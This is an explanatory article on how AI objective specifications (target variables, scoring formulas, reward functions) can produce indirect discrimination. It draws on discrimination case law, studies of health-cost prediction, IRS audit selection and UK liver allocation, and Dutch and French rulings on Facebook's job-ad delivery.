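# Auditing AI objectives for neutral rules with discriminatory effects

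## What is an objective specification, and when is a neutral rule discriminatory?

An objective specification tells an artificial intelligence (AI) system what counts as success. A bank that wants software to sort loan applications has to define a good applicant in a form a computer can use. A company that trains a chatbot has to define a good answer. These definitions rarely mention race, sex, age or disability, yet they can leave one group worse off than another. Discrimination law has had a doctrine for such rules since the 1970s. Under that doctrine, the questions are whether a rule that treats everyone alike burdens a protected group and, if so, whether the people who apply the rule can justify it. Auditors of an AI objective put the same questions to the system's designers.

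### The forms an objective takes

Objectives take five main forms, and many systems combine several. A target variable is the measurable quantity a model learns to predict, often as a stand-in for something nobody can measure directly. A scoring formula adds up factors using weights that a person set in advance. A reward function, used in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), gives the system numerical credit for each outcome it brings about. When developers can't write a formula for a good result, they may use a reward model, which learns from human or AI judgements how to score outputs. They then use those scores to train another model. Written rules of behaviour describe in ordinary language how a system should act, and developers train the system on them or include them in its instructions.

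| Form | Example | What the designers could have chosen instead |
|---|---|---|
| Target variable | Predict which job applicants will rarely be late | Predict sales, or length of stay |
| Scoring formula | Rank would-be tenants 60% on credit score, 40% on income | Rank them on their record of paying rent |
| Reward function | One point for each parcel a courier delivers within the hour | One point for each parcel that arrives undamaged |
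| Reward model | Score chatbot answers as raters in one country would | Recruit raters elsewhere, or instruct them differently |
| Written rules | "Reply in formal English" | "Reply in the style the user writes in" |

Somebody chose each objective in the middle column, and a competent designer could have chosen the one on the right. For some tasks the choice hardly matters. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a report for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) points out that people roughly agree on which emails are spam, but not on who is a good employee. The report gives the example of an employer who chooses punctuality as the measure. Suppose that people with an immigrant background are on average poorer, live further from work and so arrive late more often. A model that selects for punctuality would then put them at a disadvantage,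 even if they outperform their colleagues at everything else.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

A protected characteristic is a ground, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as when a police force refuses to recruit women. A facially neutral rule applies to everyone in the same terms and mentions no protected characteristic. It is indirectly discriminatory if it puts a protected group at a disadvantage and whoever applies it cannot justify it.

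Minimum heights for police recruits are a textbook example of a neutral rule that can be discriminatory. For the 2007–2008 academic year, Greece required every candidate for its police schools, male or female, to be at least 1.70 metres tall. Maria-Eleni Kalliri was 1.68 metres tall, and her local police station returned her application. She sued, and Greece's Council of State asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether EU law permitted the requirement. In *Kalliri* (2017), the Court held that the requirement was not direct discrimination, because it treated men and women identically. But far more women than men are shorter than 1.70 metres, so it was indirect discrimination unless Greece could justify it.

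Greece argued that effective policing required certain physical attributes. The Court accepted that aim but doubted that a minimum height was a suitable way to achieve it. It reasoned that directing traffic takes no great strength, that short people do not necessarily lack physical aptitude, and that a test of physical ability would serve the same purpose while disadvantaging women less. Until 2003, Greece had set a lower minimum for women, 1.65 metres. The Court left the final decision to the Greek judges but made clear that the rule did not look justified. Height played the same role as a target variable in a model, because the police used it as an easily measured proxy for an ability they had not measured.

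A minimum height of 1.70 metres can indirectly discriminate against women even though some women are taller than that, and even if nobody acted because of sex. The UK Supreme Court explained in *Essop and others v Home Office (UK Border Agency)* (2017) that direct discrimination requires a causal link between the protected characteristic and the worse treatment, while indirect discrimination requires one between the rule and the disadvantage.

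### *Griggs v. Duke Power*

The doctrine began with a dispute at the Duke Power Company's Dan River power station in North Carolina. Until 1965 the company openly restricted Black employees there to the Labor department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other four departments. Since 1955 it had also required a high school diploma from anyone starting work outside Labor. When it ended the open restriction in 1965, it extended the diploma requirement to employees who wanted to transfer out of Labor. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal ban on employment discrimination, took effect, the company added two aptitude tests for new employees who wanted jobs outside Labor. From September, existing employees without a diploma could transfer if they passed a general intelligence test and a mechanical comprehension test. The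 pass marks were close to the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

Thirteen of the plant's 14 Black employees sued. The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) relies on indirect figures and cites no pass rates from the plant. For the diploma requirement, it uses the 1960 census, in which 34% of white men and 12% of Black men in North Carolina had finished high school. For the tests, it cites another case, in which 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates had passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used. The Court attributed these very large gaps to the inferior schooling that Black people in the state had received under segregation.

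The lower courts had found no intention to discriminate behind the diploma and test requirements, and the company paid two thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school. The Supreme Court held that good intent was no defence, because Congress had aimed the Act at the "consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". An employer whose requirement shut out Black workers therefore had to show that the requirement was related to the job. Duke Power could not show this, having adopted both requirements without any meaningful study of how they related to performance. A vice president testified only that the company thought they would generally improve the workforce. White employees who had joined before the diploma rule were still doing their jobs satisfactorily and winning promotion.

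The Court allowed testing, and it said that Congress had not told employers to prefer less qualified applicants. But it required a test to "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". One could require the same of a target variable.

### From America to Britain and the European Union

The first drafts of Britain's Sex Discrimination Bill covered direct discrimination only. Sooben (1990), in *The Origins of the Race Relations Act*, identifies Home Secretary Roy Jenkins's 1974 visit to the United States as the turning point. In February 1975, Jenkins told Parliament that he was considering what lessons to draw from American practice (Hansard, 1975). The Sex Discrimination Act 1975 and the Race Relations Act 1976 both prohibited indirect discrimination.

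*Indirect Discrimination 15 Years on* (Howard, 2015) traces the idea from there into European law. The EU's court took it up in a 1981 case on hourly pay and a 1986 case on pensions, both about part-time workers, most of whom were women. A 1997 directive wrote the concept into sex discrimination legislation, and directives in 2000 extended it to race, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. The definition then came back into British law, and the Equality Act 2010 contains a very similar one.

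American lawyers call direct discrimination "disparate treatment" and indirect discrimination "disparate impact", but direct discrimination and disparate treatment are not exactly the same. Kelly-Lyth's *Algorithmic discrimination* (2025) explains that disparate treatment requires either intention or an explicit classification by group, while European direct discrimination does not require intention.

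### How a claim proceeds

A claimant first identifies the rule. In the United States this must be a particular employment practice. In Europe it is a "provision, criterion or practice", a phrase that, as Howard notes, seems to cover informal and unwritten requirements too. The claimant then shows that the rule puts the group at a disadvantage, commonly with figures on the disparate effect, which is the measured difference in outcomes between groups. Courts differ on how large it must be. Whoever applies the rule must then justify it or lose. A European defendant must show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. An American employer must show that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the employer can lose if the claimant points to an equally effective practice with a smaller disparate effect and the employer refuses to adopt it, as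 the Office of Legal Counsel describes in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). European courts consider such alternatives as part of the justification. In both systems, then, a disparate effect alone does not make a rule unlawful. The UK Supreme Court remarked that there is "no shame" in having to justify a rule, since the reasons may be very good, as with fitness standards for firefighters.

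The American version of the doctrine is in dispute. In a June 2026 opinion, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the agency that enforces Title VII that its guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for disparate effects alone. The opinion reads the statute as covering only practices that reflect a "significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reply that the doctrine is in the statute's express text and that the opinion does not bind the courts, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). The Supreme Court is also about to review the role of disparate-impact evidence in a school admissions case, and Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* notes that its decision could affect employment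 law.

This dispute matters for AI because it affects which developers the law covers. Howard reports two reasons for prohibiting indirect discrimination. The first is to stop people from using neutral rules to evade the ban on direct discrimination. Duke Power is an obvious possible example, since it introduced its tests on the day the ban took effect. The second is to remove disadvantages that equal treatment leaves in place. A developer who picks a target variable because the data are available is not evading the ban, so only the second reason applies. If the Office of Legal Counsel is right, American law would seldom apply to such a developer.

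### Why apply the doctrine to AI objectives?

A trained model has more in common with the Greek height requirement than with a prejudiced recruiter. Training searches for the settings that score best on the objective. The finished model then applies those settings to everyone it assesses, and usually nobody involved wished any group harm. The main difference from the older cases is scale. Duke Power's requirements applied to a plant with 95 employees, whereas a single hiring model can sort applications for many employers at once. A law against direct discrimination alone would miss most of the problem, because often nobody has made a hostile decision.

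The law on neutral rules does not fit AI objectives perfectly, because courts examine the rule that people encounter. A scoring formula is such a rule, but a reward function shapes a model during training, and people encounter only the model. The objective is therefore one step removed from the practice that a claimant would challenge. The developer who builds the system and sets its objective may also be separate from the deployer who uses it on people, and the deployer would more often be the one in court.

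Another difficulty is that courts normally see a rule after it has deprived someone of a job or a promotion, when there is a claimant, a known group of affected people and some record of the results. A developer choosing between two objectives has none of these. European law leaves some room for looking ahead. Since 2000 its definition of indirect discrimination has covered rules that "would put" a group at a disadvantage, and Howard argues that a claimant need not prove that the disadvantage has already occurred. In *Essop* the UK Supreme Court endorsed the remark that a wise employer monitors how its practices affect different groups and tries to modify those with a disparate impact. But Weerts stresses in *Law: Fairness and Discrimination*, a chapter for computer scientists, that the law almost never prescribes a statistical measure of fairness, and that compliance in the EU depends much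 more on the reasons behind design choices.

Some disparate effects are easy to foresee. Anyone with a table of average heights could have predicted who would fail the Greek requirement, and the census figures in *Griggs* were already five years old when Duke Power extended its diploma rule. Other effects are hard to explain even after they are found, as in *Essop*. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, required staff to pass a general skills test before they could seek promotion to certain grades. A report it commissioned in 2010 found that ethnic minority candidates passed at 40.3% of the rate of white candidates, and that candidates aged 35 or over passed at 37.4% of the rate of younger ones. Nobody knew why the rates differed. The Court held that the claimants did not have to explain the gap, which helps people who sue over an opaque test, but the test's designer still doesn't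 know what to change. An AI objective's effects may be as predictable as the height rule's or as unexplained as the Home Office test's, and its developer may not know which. The legal test was built for courts to judge a rule after it has caused harm, so it is an open question whether developers can use it beforehand.

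## How can an objective that names no group disadvantage one?

Researchers have traced disparate effects to the objective itself in three well-documented cases. Software for American health programmes predicted what patients would cost instead of how ill they were. The US tax authority concentrated on one kind of underpaid tax. Britain's transplant service counted only the first five years of benefit from a new liver. The designers had practical reasons for these choices. Even perfect predictions would not have removed the disadvantage in any of the three cases.

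### Predicting cost instead of need

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products. It used a year of a patient's insurance claims data, including diagnoses, medicines, costs, age and sex but not race, to predict the cost of the patient's care the following year. The software predicted cost because insurers already record it and nobody records need.

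The study used scores and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified for the programme automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. A count of diagnoses is only a proxy for health, but laboratory results showed the same pattern. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia.

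The software worked as a predictor of cost, its target. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But cost did not track illness equally well in both groups. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients, even though everyone in the study had insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments because of transport, work or child care, distrust of the health system, and doctors' prejudices.

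They also estimated who would have qualified if the software had measured illness correctly. In a simulation, they replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No developer could reach that figure just by choosing another target, because the simulation used each patient's race and actual later health. In a second experiment, closer to a developer's real options, the researchers trained three new models on the same inputs, again without race, and changed only the target.

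| Target variable | Share of all costs in the top 3% of scores | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share nearly doubled between the first row and the last, but the model in the last row was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. That may not matter much, since the programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, and total cost was never obviously the best measure of who would benefit.

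Doctors had the final say over enrolment, but they corrected little of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, and would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among people with similar scores.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. At equal scores, the Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than the white patients. The researchers and the company then kept the inputs and the training method but replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

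The hospital data behind these results end in 2015, and the 84% comes from an experiment, not a product in use. Later work has looked for quicker ways to detect a biased target. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) reports that a method called AEquity could identify the least biased of the same three targets from a sample of 1,024 patients. The method would help a developer who already has several candidate targets, but it can't supply a target that nobody has recorded.

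### Why a better model does not help

A short formula describes what went wrong. Let *T* be the thing the designers care about, *M* the target they measure, and *e* the error, meaning the difference between the two:

*M* = *T* + *e*

Suppose the error is *a* for everyone in group A and *b* for everyone in group B. A perfect model outputs *M* exactly, and its user selects everyone whose *M* reaches a cut-off *c*. A member of group A then qualifies if *T* is at least *c* − *a*, and a member of group B if *T* is at least *c* − *b*. The two groups' thresholds on *T*, the thing that matters, therefore differ by *b* − *a*.

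In the health case, one can express a patient's need as the amount an equally ill white patient would cost. The error is then zero for white patients and about −$1,801 for Black patients. If the cut-off were $10,000, a Black patient would qualify only if they were as ill as a white patient who costs $11,801. The $1,801 is an average over people with very different illnesses, so the gap at any particular cut-off may be larger or smaller.

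The formula does not include the model's accuracy. More data or a more powerful model brings the output closer to *M*, which already contains the error. Accuracy statistics calculated against *M* cannot reveal the error either, which is why the health software looked unbiased to anyone who checked its cost predictions. Finding the error requires a separate measure of *T*, such as the one the researchers took from medical records.

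If *a* equals *b*, the target is wrong by the same amount for both groups, so they face the same threshold. Such a target may be useless, but it does not favour either group. The same reasoning applies when an advertising system uses clicks to measure interest or a reward model uses raters' approval to measure quality. Errors can change with circumstances, so a gap between groups that was absent in testing may appear later.

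### Counting one kind of underpaid tax

Sometimes designers can measure what they want reasonably well, but cause harm through how much of it they choose to count. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied about 148 million US tax returns for 2014 and some 780,000 audits. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, does not record race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from names and neighbourhoods, and checked their method against voter records from North Carolina. They combined these probabilities with the audit data in two ways, one that tends to understate the racial gap and one that tends to overstate it, and estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. They found similar gaps in other years from 2010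 to 2018, and they note that a 2024 working paper by Derby, Dowd and Mortenson independently confirmed the gap among tenants of tax-subsidised apartments.

Most of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supplements the earnings of low- and middle-income workers. The IRS audits these claimants more than four times as often as other taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit. Together, these two facts accounted for only about a fifth of the gap in the researchers' main calculation. Around 70% came from the IRS auditing Black claimants more often than other claimants. This difference remained when the researchers compared people who had underpaid by similar amounts, so larger underpayments alone don't explain it.

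To find the cause, Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 audits of taxpayers whom the IRS had picked at random. These audits show what the IRS would have found on an ordinary return, so the researchers could test whom different objectives would select. They ran each objective twice, once with a trained model's predictions and once as if the result of every audit were known in advance. The figures below assume that the IRS audits 1.45% of claimants, as it did in 2014, and use the method that tends to understate the gap.

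| What the selection looks for | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Overclaimed credits, known in advance | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| All underpaid tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| All underpaid tax, known in advance | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the objective from overclaimed credits to all underpaid tax reversed the gap. The largest underpayments came from people, disproportionately not Black, who hid so much business income that they seemed poor enough for the credit. Mistakes about children were more common among Black claimants, and random audits found a wrongly listed dependant on 26.6% of their returns, against 16.3% for other claimants. The researchers think family structure is part of the reason, since the rules generally stop people from claiming an unmarried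 partner's child even if they help support the child. The most the government can lose from a mistake about a child is the credits attached to that child, but its losses from hidden income have no such limit. An objective limited to credits therefore leaves out most of what the business owners owe.

The IRS keeps the details of its own selection method confidential, so the link to its objective is an inference, but a good one. Government documents describe the main audit programme for these claimants as a search for people who are ineligible for credits, and the simulated search for credits produced almost the same gap as the real audits. Bad predictions also widened the gap, from 1.08 percentage points when the simulation was given every result in advance to 1.75 points when it used predictions. Missing records may have contributed, because the birth certificates of children on Black taxpayers'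 returns more often lacked the father's details.

Another design choice is whether to predict if a taxpayer has underpaid or by how much. Suppose one return has a 90% chance of a $500 error and another has a 40% chance of a $10,000 error. A model that predicts whether there is an error ranks the first return higher, while a model that predicts expected dollars ranks the second higher, because $4,000 is more than $450. Ranking by probability therefore favours small, common errors, and it can change which income groups the IRS audits, a question that Black and colleagues studied in 2022. But when Elzayn and colleagues compared the two kinds of model in the search for overclaimed credits, they found no evidence that the choice was driving the racial gap.

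Cost also pushes selection towards credits. The IRS spends about $23 to audit a claimant without substantial business income, usually by post, and about $370 to audit one with it. An agency that wants many audits for its money will choose the first kind. In the simulations, changing the objective to all underpaid tax raised the share of audited returns with substantial business income from 3% to 93%, and the cost of the audits rose nearly tenfold. The extra tax detected far exceeded the extra cost. When the researchers held expensive audits at their current share, the new objective selected more Black claimants than it did without that limit, but still fewer than the IRS did. The preference for cheap audits therefore explains at most part of the gap.

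Whether the "true goal" is to find all underpaid tax is a political question. The high audit rate for these claimants dates to a 1997 deal in which the Clinton administration preserved funding for the credit by agreeing to stricter enforcement. But Congress does not require the IRS to prioritize overclaimed credits over other underpayments.

### Stopping the count after five years

An objective may measure the right thing but stop measuring too early. In 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that allocates donated organs in the UK, began matching livers to named adult patients nationally. Before then, it offered livers to hospitals by region, and the hospitals chose patients by need (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*). According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the change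 was meant to gain more years of life from the available livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

For most patients, a Transplant Benefit Score determines who is offered a liver. NHS Blood and Transplant defines it as a patient's estimated survival over five years with the liver on offer, minus estimated survival over five years on the waiting list. Survival after the fifth year is not counted. In an invented example, a 30-year-old would live 3 years without a transplant and 35 with one, and a 65-year-old would live 1 year without and 12 with. The transplant would give the younger patient 32 extra years and the older one 11. With the five-year limit, the younger patient's benefit is 5 − 3 = 2 years and the older patient's is 5 − 1 = 4, so the liver goes to the older patient. The formula's error is leaving out the benefit after year five, which is largest for the young.

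Attia and colleagues (2024) found this pattern when they modelled the scores using data from 1,808 patients at Edinburgh's transplant unit, in a study that seven patient organisations quote in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). Older and younger patients were equally ill by the standard measures, but the median score was 1,317 days of benefit for patients aged 60 or over and 706 for those aged 25 to 49. Predicted survival with a transplant was almost the same, at 1,599 and 1,573 days, not far below the five-year maximum of about 1,826. The difference came from predicted survival without a transplant, which was 263 days for the older patients and 861 for the younger.

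*Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, quotes a patient group that warned in 2015, three years before the launch, that a five-year limit would understate the benefit to younger people. The developers had chosen five years because data were readily available for that period but not for longer ones. The health software predicted cost for much the same reason.

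Narayanan and colleagues point out that the score predicts about four and a half years of survival with a transplant for almost everyone, so in practice it mostly ranks patients by how soon they would die without one. Urgency is a respectable basis for sharing out livers, and it serves the aim of preventing deaths on the waiting list, though the results are mixed. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list was 10% to 11% before the scheme and has ranged from 6% to 12% since. But the score's name refers to benefit, and ranking by urgency instead has left younger patients waiting longer. According to Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people*, patients aged 26 to 39 waited about 40 days longer than those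 over 60 before 2018. The gap later reached 156 days. In BBC News's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*, NHS Blood and Transplant said that difficult decisions have to be made and that the system saves lives.

The scheme's managers have corrected other faults. The original score treated patients with liver cancer as likely to survive longer on the list than similar patients without it, so cancer patients rarely received offers in the first three years. New estimates in October 2022 addressed this, and in May 2023 the managers removed the effect of being a hospital inpatient from part of the calculation. Neither change altered the five-year limit. It was still in place in April 2025, when the patient organisations asked an official review to reconsider how the score treats age. The review's committee has since made recommendations, and PSC Support's *NLOS: Our Response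 to the Review* agrees that the scheme has to change. In late 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant (2025) said that its statisticians were still helping to evaluate and implement any changes the review required.

### Why deleting the protected characteristic does not help

Excluding the protected characteristic from a model's inputs does not always prevent discriminatory effects. The health software excluded race, and the IRS had no record of it. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) gives the example of a model that advises on parole. Its developers can take out ethnicity and leave in the number of previous offences, but that number partly reflects whom the police chose to watch. The number is therefore a proxy, a neutral-looking variable that carries information about the protected characteristic. Developers who remove every such variable may have no data left.

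As the formula shows, a proxy is enough, because a model trained to predict *M* will use any input that helps predict the error as well as any that helps predict *T*. The health software's inputs included the previous year's spending. If two patients are equally ill but one has trouble getting to a doctor, that patient probably spent less last year and will probably spend less next year. The software can predict this lower spending correctly without knowing anyone's race. Deleting race from the inputs would work only if none of the remaining inputs carried information about the error. The choice of inputs is therefore a separate problem whenever the target is biased, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines it in the health-cost case.

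Restoring race to the inputs would have changed little, because the scores already predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The experiment with three targets is the clearest evidence that the choice of target matters. All three models used the same inputs, which excluded race, but the Black share of the top group ranged from 14.1% to 26.7%.

The liver score is different because age is one of its 28 inputs. Dropping age would probably move younger patients up the list, since they are as ill as older patients. But the predictions would get worse, and the score would still not count the decades after year five. Narayanan and colleagues advise against this option. They would prefer better data, or a constraint that keeps the age distribution of recipients close to what society considers fair. They also observe that public information about the score emphasized its list of inputs, although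 the target often matters more for fairness.

Leaving a characteristic out of the records makes a disparate effect harder to find. The IRS does not record race, so Elzayn and colleagues needed names, addresses and North Carolina's voter files to estimate a gap that the agency could otherwise have calculated directly.

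## How did an advertising objective come to be ruled indirectly discriminatory?

In 2025, equality bodies in the Netherlands and France found that Facebook's system for distributing job advertisements indirectly discriminated by sex. The advertisers in the test cases had not targeted either sex, and Facebook's owner, Meta, did not allow them to. Facebook's software chose who saw the advertisements, and its objective was to find the people most likely to respond.

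### How Facebook chooses who sees an ad

An advertiser writes the ad, describes an audience (all adults in France, say), sets a budget and picks an objective, such as views, clicks or sales. Facebook then decides which members of that audience see the ad. Whenever a user's screen has room for an ad, Facebook holds an automatic auction among the ads aimed at that user, and it usually places the bids on the advertisers' behalf. The highest bid does not always win. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks the ads:

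total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on a link. In an invented example, a garage and a nursery both advertise jobs, bid $1 and have the same quality score. Facebook predicts that a woman has a 1% chance of clicking on the garage's ad and a 2% chance of clicking on the nursery's, so the nursery wins. If Facebook made the same predictions for every woman, no woman would see the garage's ad, although one in a hundred would have clicked on it. An auction can therefore turn a modest difference in interest into a large difference in who hears about a job, even when the predictions are correct.

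### Tests from outside the company

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent more than $8,500 on Facebook ads to test whether this process alone could skew an audience. In their job experiment, they ran ads for 11 occupations at the same time, with the same target audience, budget and bidding strategy, so the ads faced the same competition from other advertisers and differed only in their content and the job listings they linked to. Facebook reports the sex of the people an ad reaches but not their race, so the researchers uploaded lists of white voters from some parts of North Carolina and Black voters from others, then used the locations in Facebook's reports to work out which group had seen each ad.

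The audience for the lumber job ads was over 90% male and over 70% white. The audience for the janitor job ads was over 65% female and over 75% Black. In the most extreme cases, an ad for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female, and an ad for taxi drivers reached one that was 75% Black.

The skew was present from the start of a campaign, before many users could have reacted to the ads. To test whether software was analyzing the images, the researchers took pictures that would stereotypically interest men or women and made them 98% transparent, so that users saw only a white square. When the ads targeted all American adults, the invisible "male" images still reached an audience that was about 60% men, compared with about 45% for the invisible "female" ones. Users could not have responded to images they couldn't see, so Facebook was almost certainly classifying the images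 automatically and predicting whom they would interest.

Budget, as well as optimisation, skewed who saw the ads. One ad's audience was over 55% men on a very low budget and under 45% men on a high one, probably because other advertisers bid more for women's attention. The job experiment held the budget constant, so budget cannot explain the differences between occupations.

A platform could still answer that more men than women are qualified for lumber work. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021), Imana, Korolova and Heidemann designed a test to meet that objection. They advertised two driving jobs with similar requirements, delivering pizza for Domino's and delivering groceries for Instacart. At Domino's, 98% of the drivers were men, while at Instacart more than half were women. The researchers ran both ads at once to the same audience. They couldn't know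 how many qualified women were online, but the number was the same for both ads. If the platform considered only qualifications, women should have made up about the same share of each ad's viewers.

On Facebook, the Domino's ad went to a larger share of men than the Instacart ad. The difference was statistically significant there but not on LinkedIn. After also testing pairs of ads for software engineers and sales staff, the researchers concluded that qualifications could not account for the skew on Facebook. The LinkedIn result suggests that a large platform can deliver job ads without reproducing the existing make-up of each employer's workforce, though it doesn't prove that LinkedIn's delivery had no skew.

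The campaign organisation Global Witness ran simpler tests in Britain in 2021 and complained to two British regulators. In 2022 and 2023, it advertised real jobs in six countries, including France and the Netherlands. According to its report *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023), Global Witness specified only that viewers be adults who lived in the country or had recently been there, and Facebook looked for the users most likely to click. Ekklesia reported the main results of this second round.

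| Test | Job advertised | Who saw the ad |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2021 | Mechanic | 96% men |
| | Pilot | 75% men |
| | Nursery nurse | 95% women |
| | Psychologist | 77% women |
| Six countries, 2022–2023 | Mechanic | 90.9% men |
| | Preschool teacher | 78.6% women |
| Netherlands, 2022–2023 | Chef | 79% men |
| | Receptionist | 97% women |

Unlike the Domino's and Instacart test, these figures compare very different jobs, so on their own they don't show whether qualifications or stereotypes explain who was shown each ad. But few qualifications for receptionists could explain an audience that was 97% female.

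### The Dutch opinion

In June 2023, Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights group, took the results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which assesses discrimination complaints. The Institute published opinion 2025-17 on 18 February 2025. The law firm Prakken d'Oliveira, which represented the complainants, summarised the Institute's reasoning.

The Institute first had to decide whether equal treatment law applied, since Meta was not the employer. It held that offering job advertisements on Facebook is a service, and that whoever provides a service must not discriminate by sex. It then accepted that Global Witness's research had raised a presumption of indirect discrimination. That moved the burden of proof to Meta Platforms Ireland, the company responsible for Facebook in Europe, which failed to refute the presumption. The complainants therefore did not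 have to show how the software worked, which they had no means of doing.

The complaint was about what Meta's own software did after advertisers had chosen whom to target, so Meta did not answer it by telling journalists that advertisers could not target job ads by gender. Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* reports that, according to the opinion, Meta acknowledged that gender could be one of the algorithm's data points and did not refute that this "can promote stereotyping via the algorithm". MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* explains that the software learns from what users click on, so it can build up biased profiles unless somebody checks.

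A presumption of this kind can be rebutted. In October 2023 the Institute considered a complaint from a dark-skinned student that exam-monitoring software had not recognised her face properly. Her university proved that the software had disadvantaged her no more than it did light-skinned students, and won on that point.

The most useful part of the Meta opinion for a developer is Meta's duty to monitor specifically how far its advertising algorithm reproduces stereotypes and to take measures to neutralise them. The Institute found that Meta had not shown it was doing so. On this reasoning, Meta could probably keep optimising for clicks if it measured and corrected the effect on men and women.

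The opinion is advisory, so Meta had no legal obligation to comply. But Dotto reports that a Dutch court hearing the same dispute would have to consider the Institute's findings. A Dutch lawyer also told her that the data protection regulator could respond with fines or orders to change specific algorithms.

### The dating app that reported itself

The Institute had already applied the same law to a matching algorithm. Breeze, a Dutch dating app with about 30,000 active users a month, shows each user only a few profiles a day. Its software estimates how likely two people are to like each other and favours pairs with a high estimate. It learns from profile text and users' past likes. It has no access to photographs, and the company does not ask about ethnicity.

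de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case*, recount how the company came to suspect its own product. Some users had said in a survey that their suggested matches were not ethnically diverse enough, and an internal check indicated that the app probably showed users with dark skin or non-Dutch origins less often. The company assumed that people often prefer partners of their own ethnicity. As most of its users were light-skinned, everyone else would receive fewer likes, and the software would learn to show them less. Breeze asked the Institute whether it was allowed to correct this.

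In opinion 2023-82, of September 2023, the Institute replied that Breeze was allowed, and in fact required, to make the correction. Individual users may choose their dates by ethnicity, but a company that turns those choices into a rule for distributing profiles is providing a service and is subject to the ban on discrimination. The Institute also said that a correction would not amount to positive discrimination, because it would give the disadvantaged users a more equal position, not a privileged one. The distinction between users' choices and a company's use of them is directly relevant to Facebook, whose software also learns from choices that users are entitled to make.

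Breeze is a much weaker guide to proof. The Institute accepted the company's assumptions without statistics, and de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius say that establishing the disadvantage would take a statistical analysis. The Institute also did not decide whether the algorithm was unlawful, since Breeze had offered no justification for it. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius think a justification was available, because matching people well is plausibly a legitimate aim and Breeze might have been able to show that no workable alternative did less harm.

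### The French decision

Two French women's groups, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, had complained with Global Witness about the same advertising system. France's Défenseur des droits, an independent rights watchdog, decided their case on 10 October 2025. HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* quotes the watchdog's finding that the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender" and discriminates indirectly. The wording is slightly odd because it sounds more like direct discrimination. Meta's acknowledgement that gender could be an input raises the same difficulty in the Dutch case.

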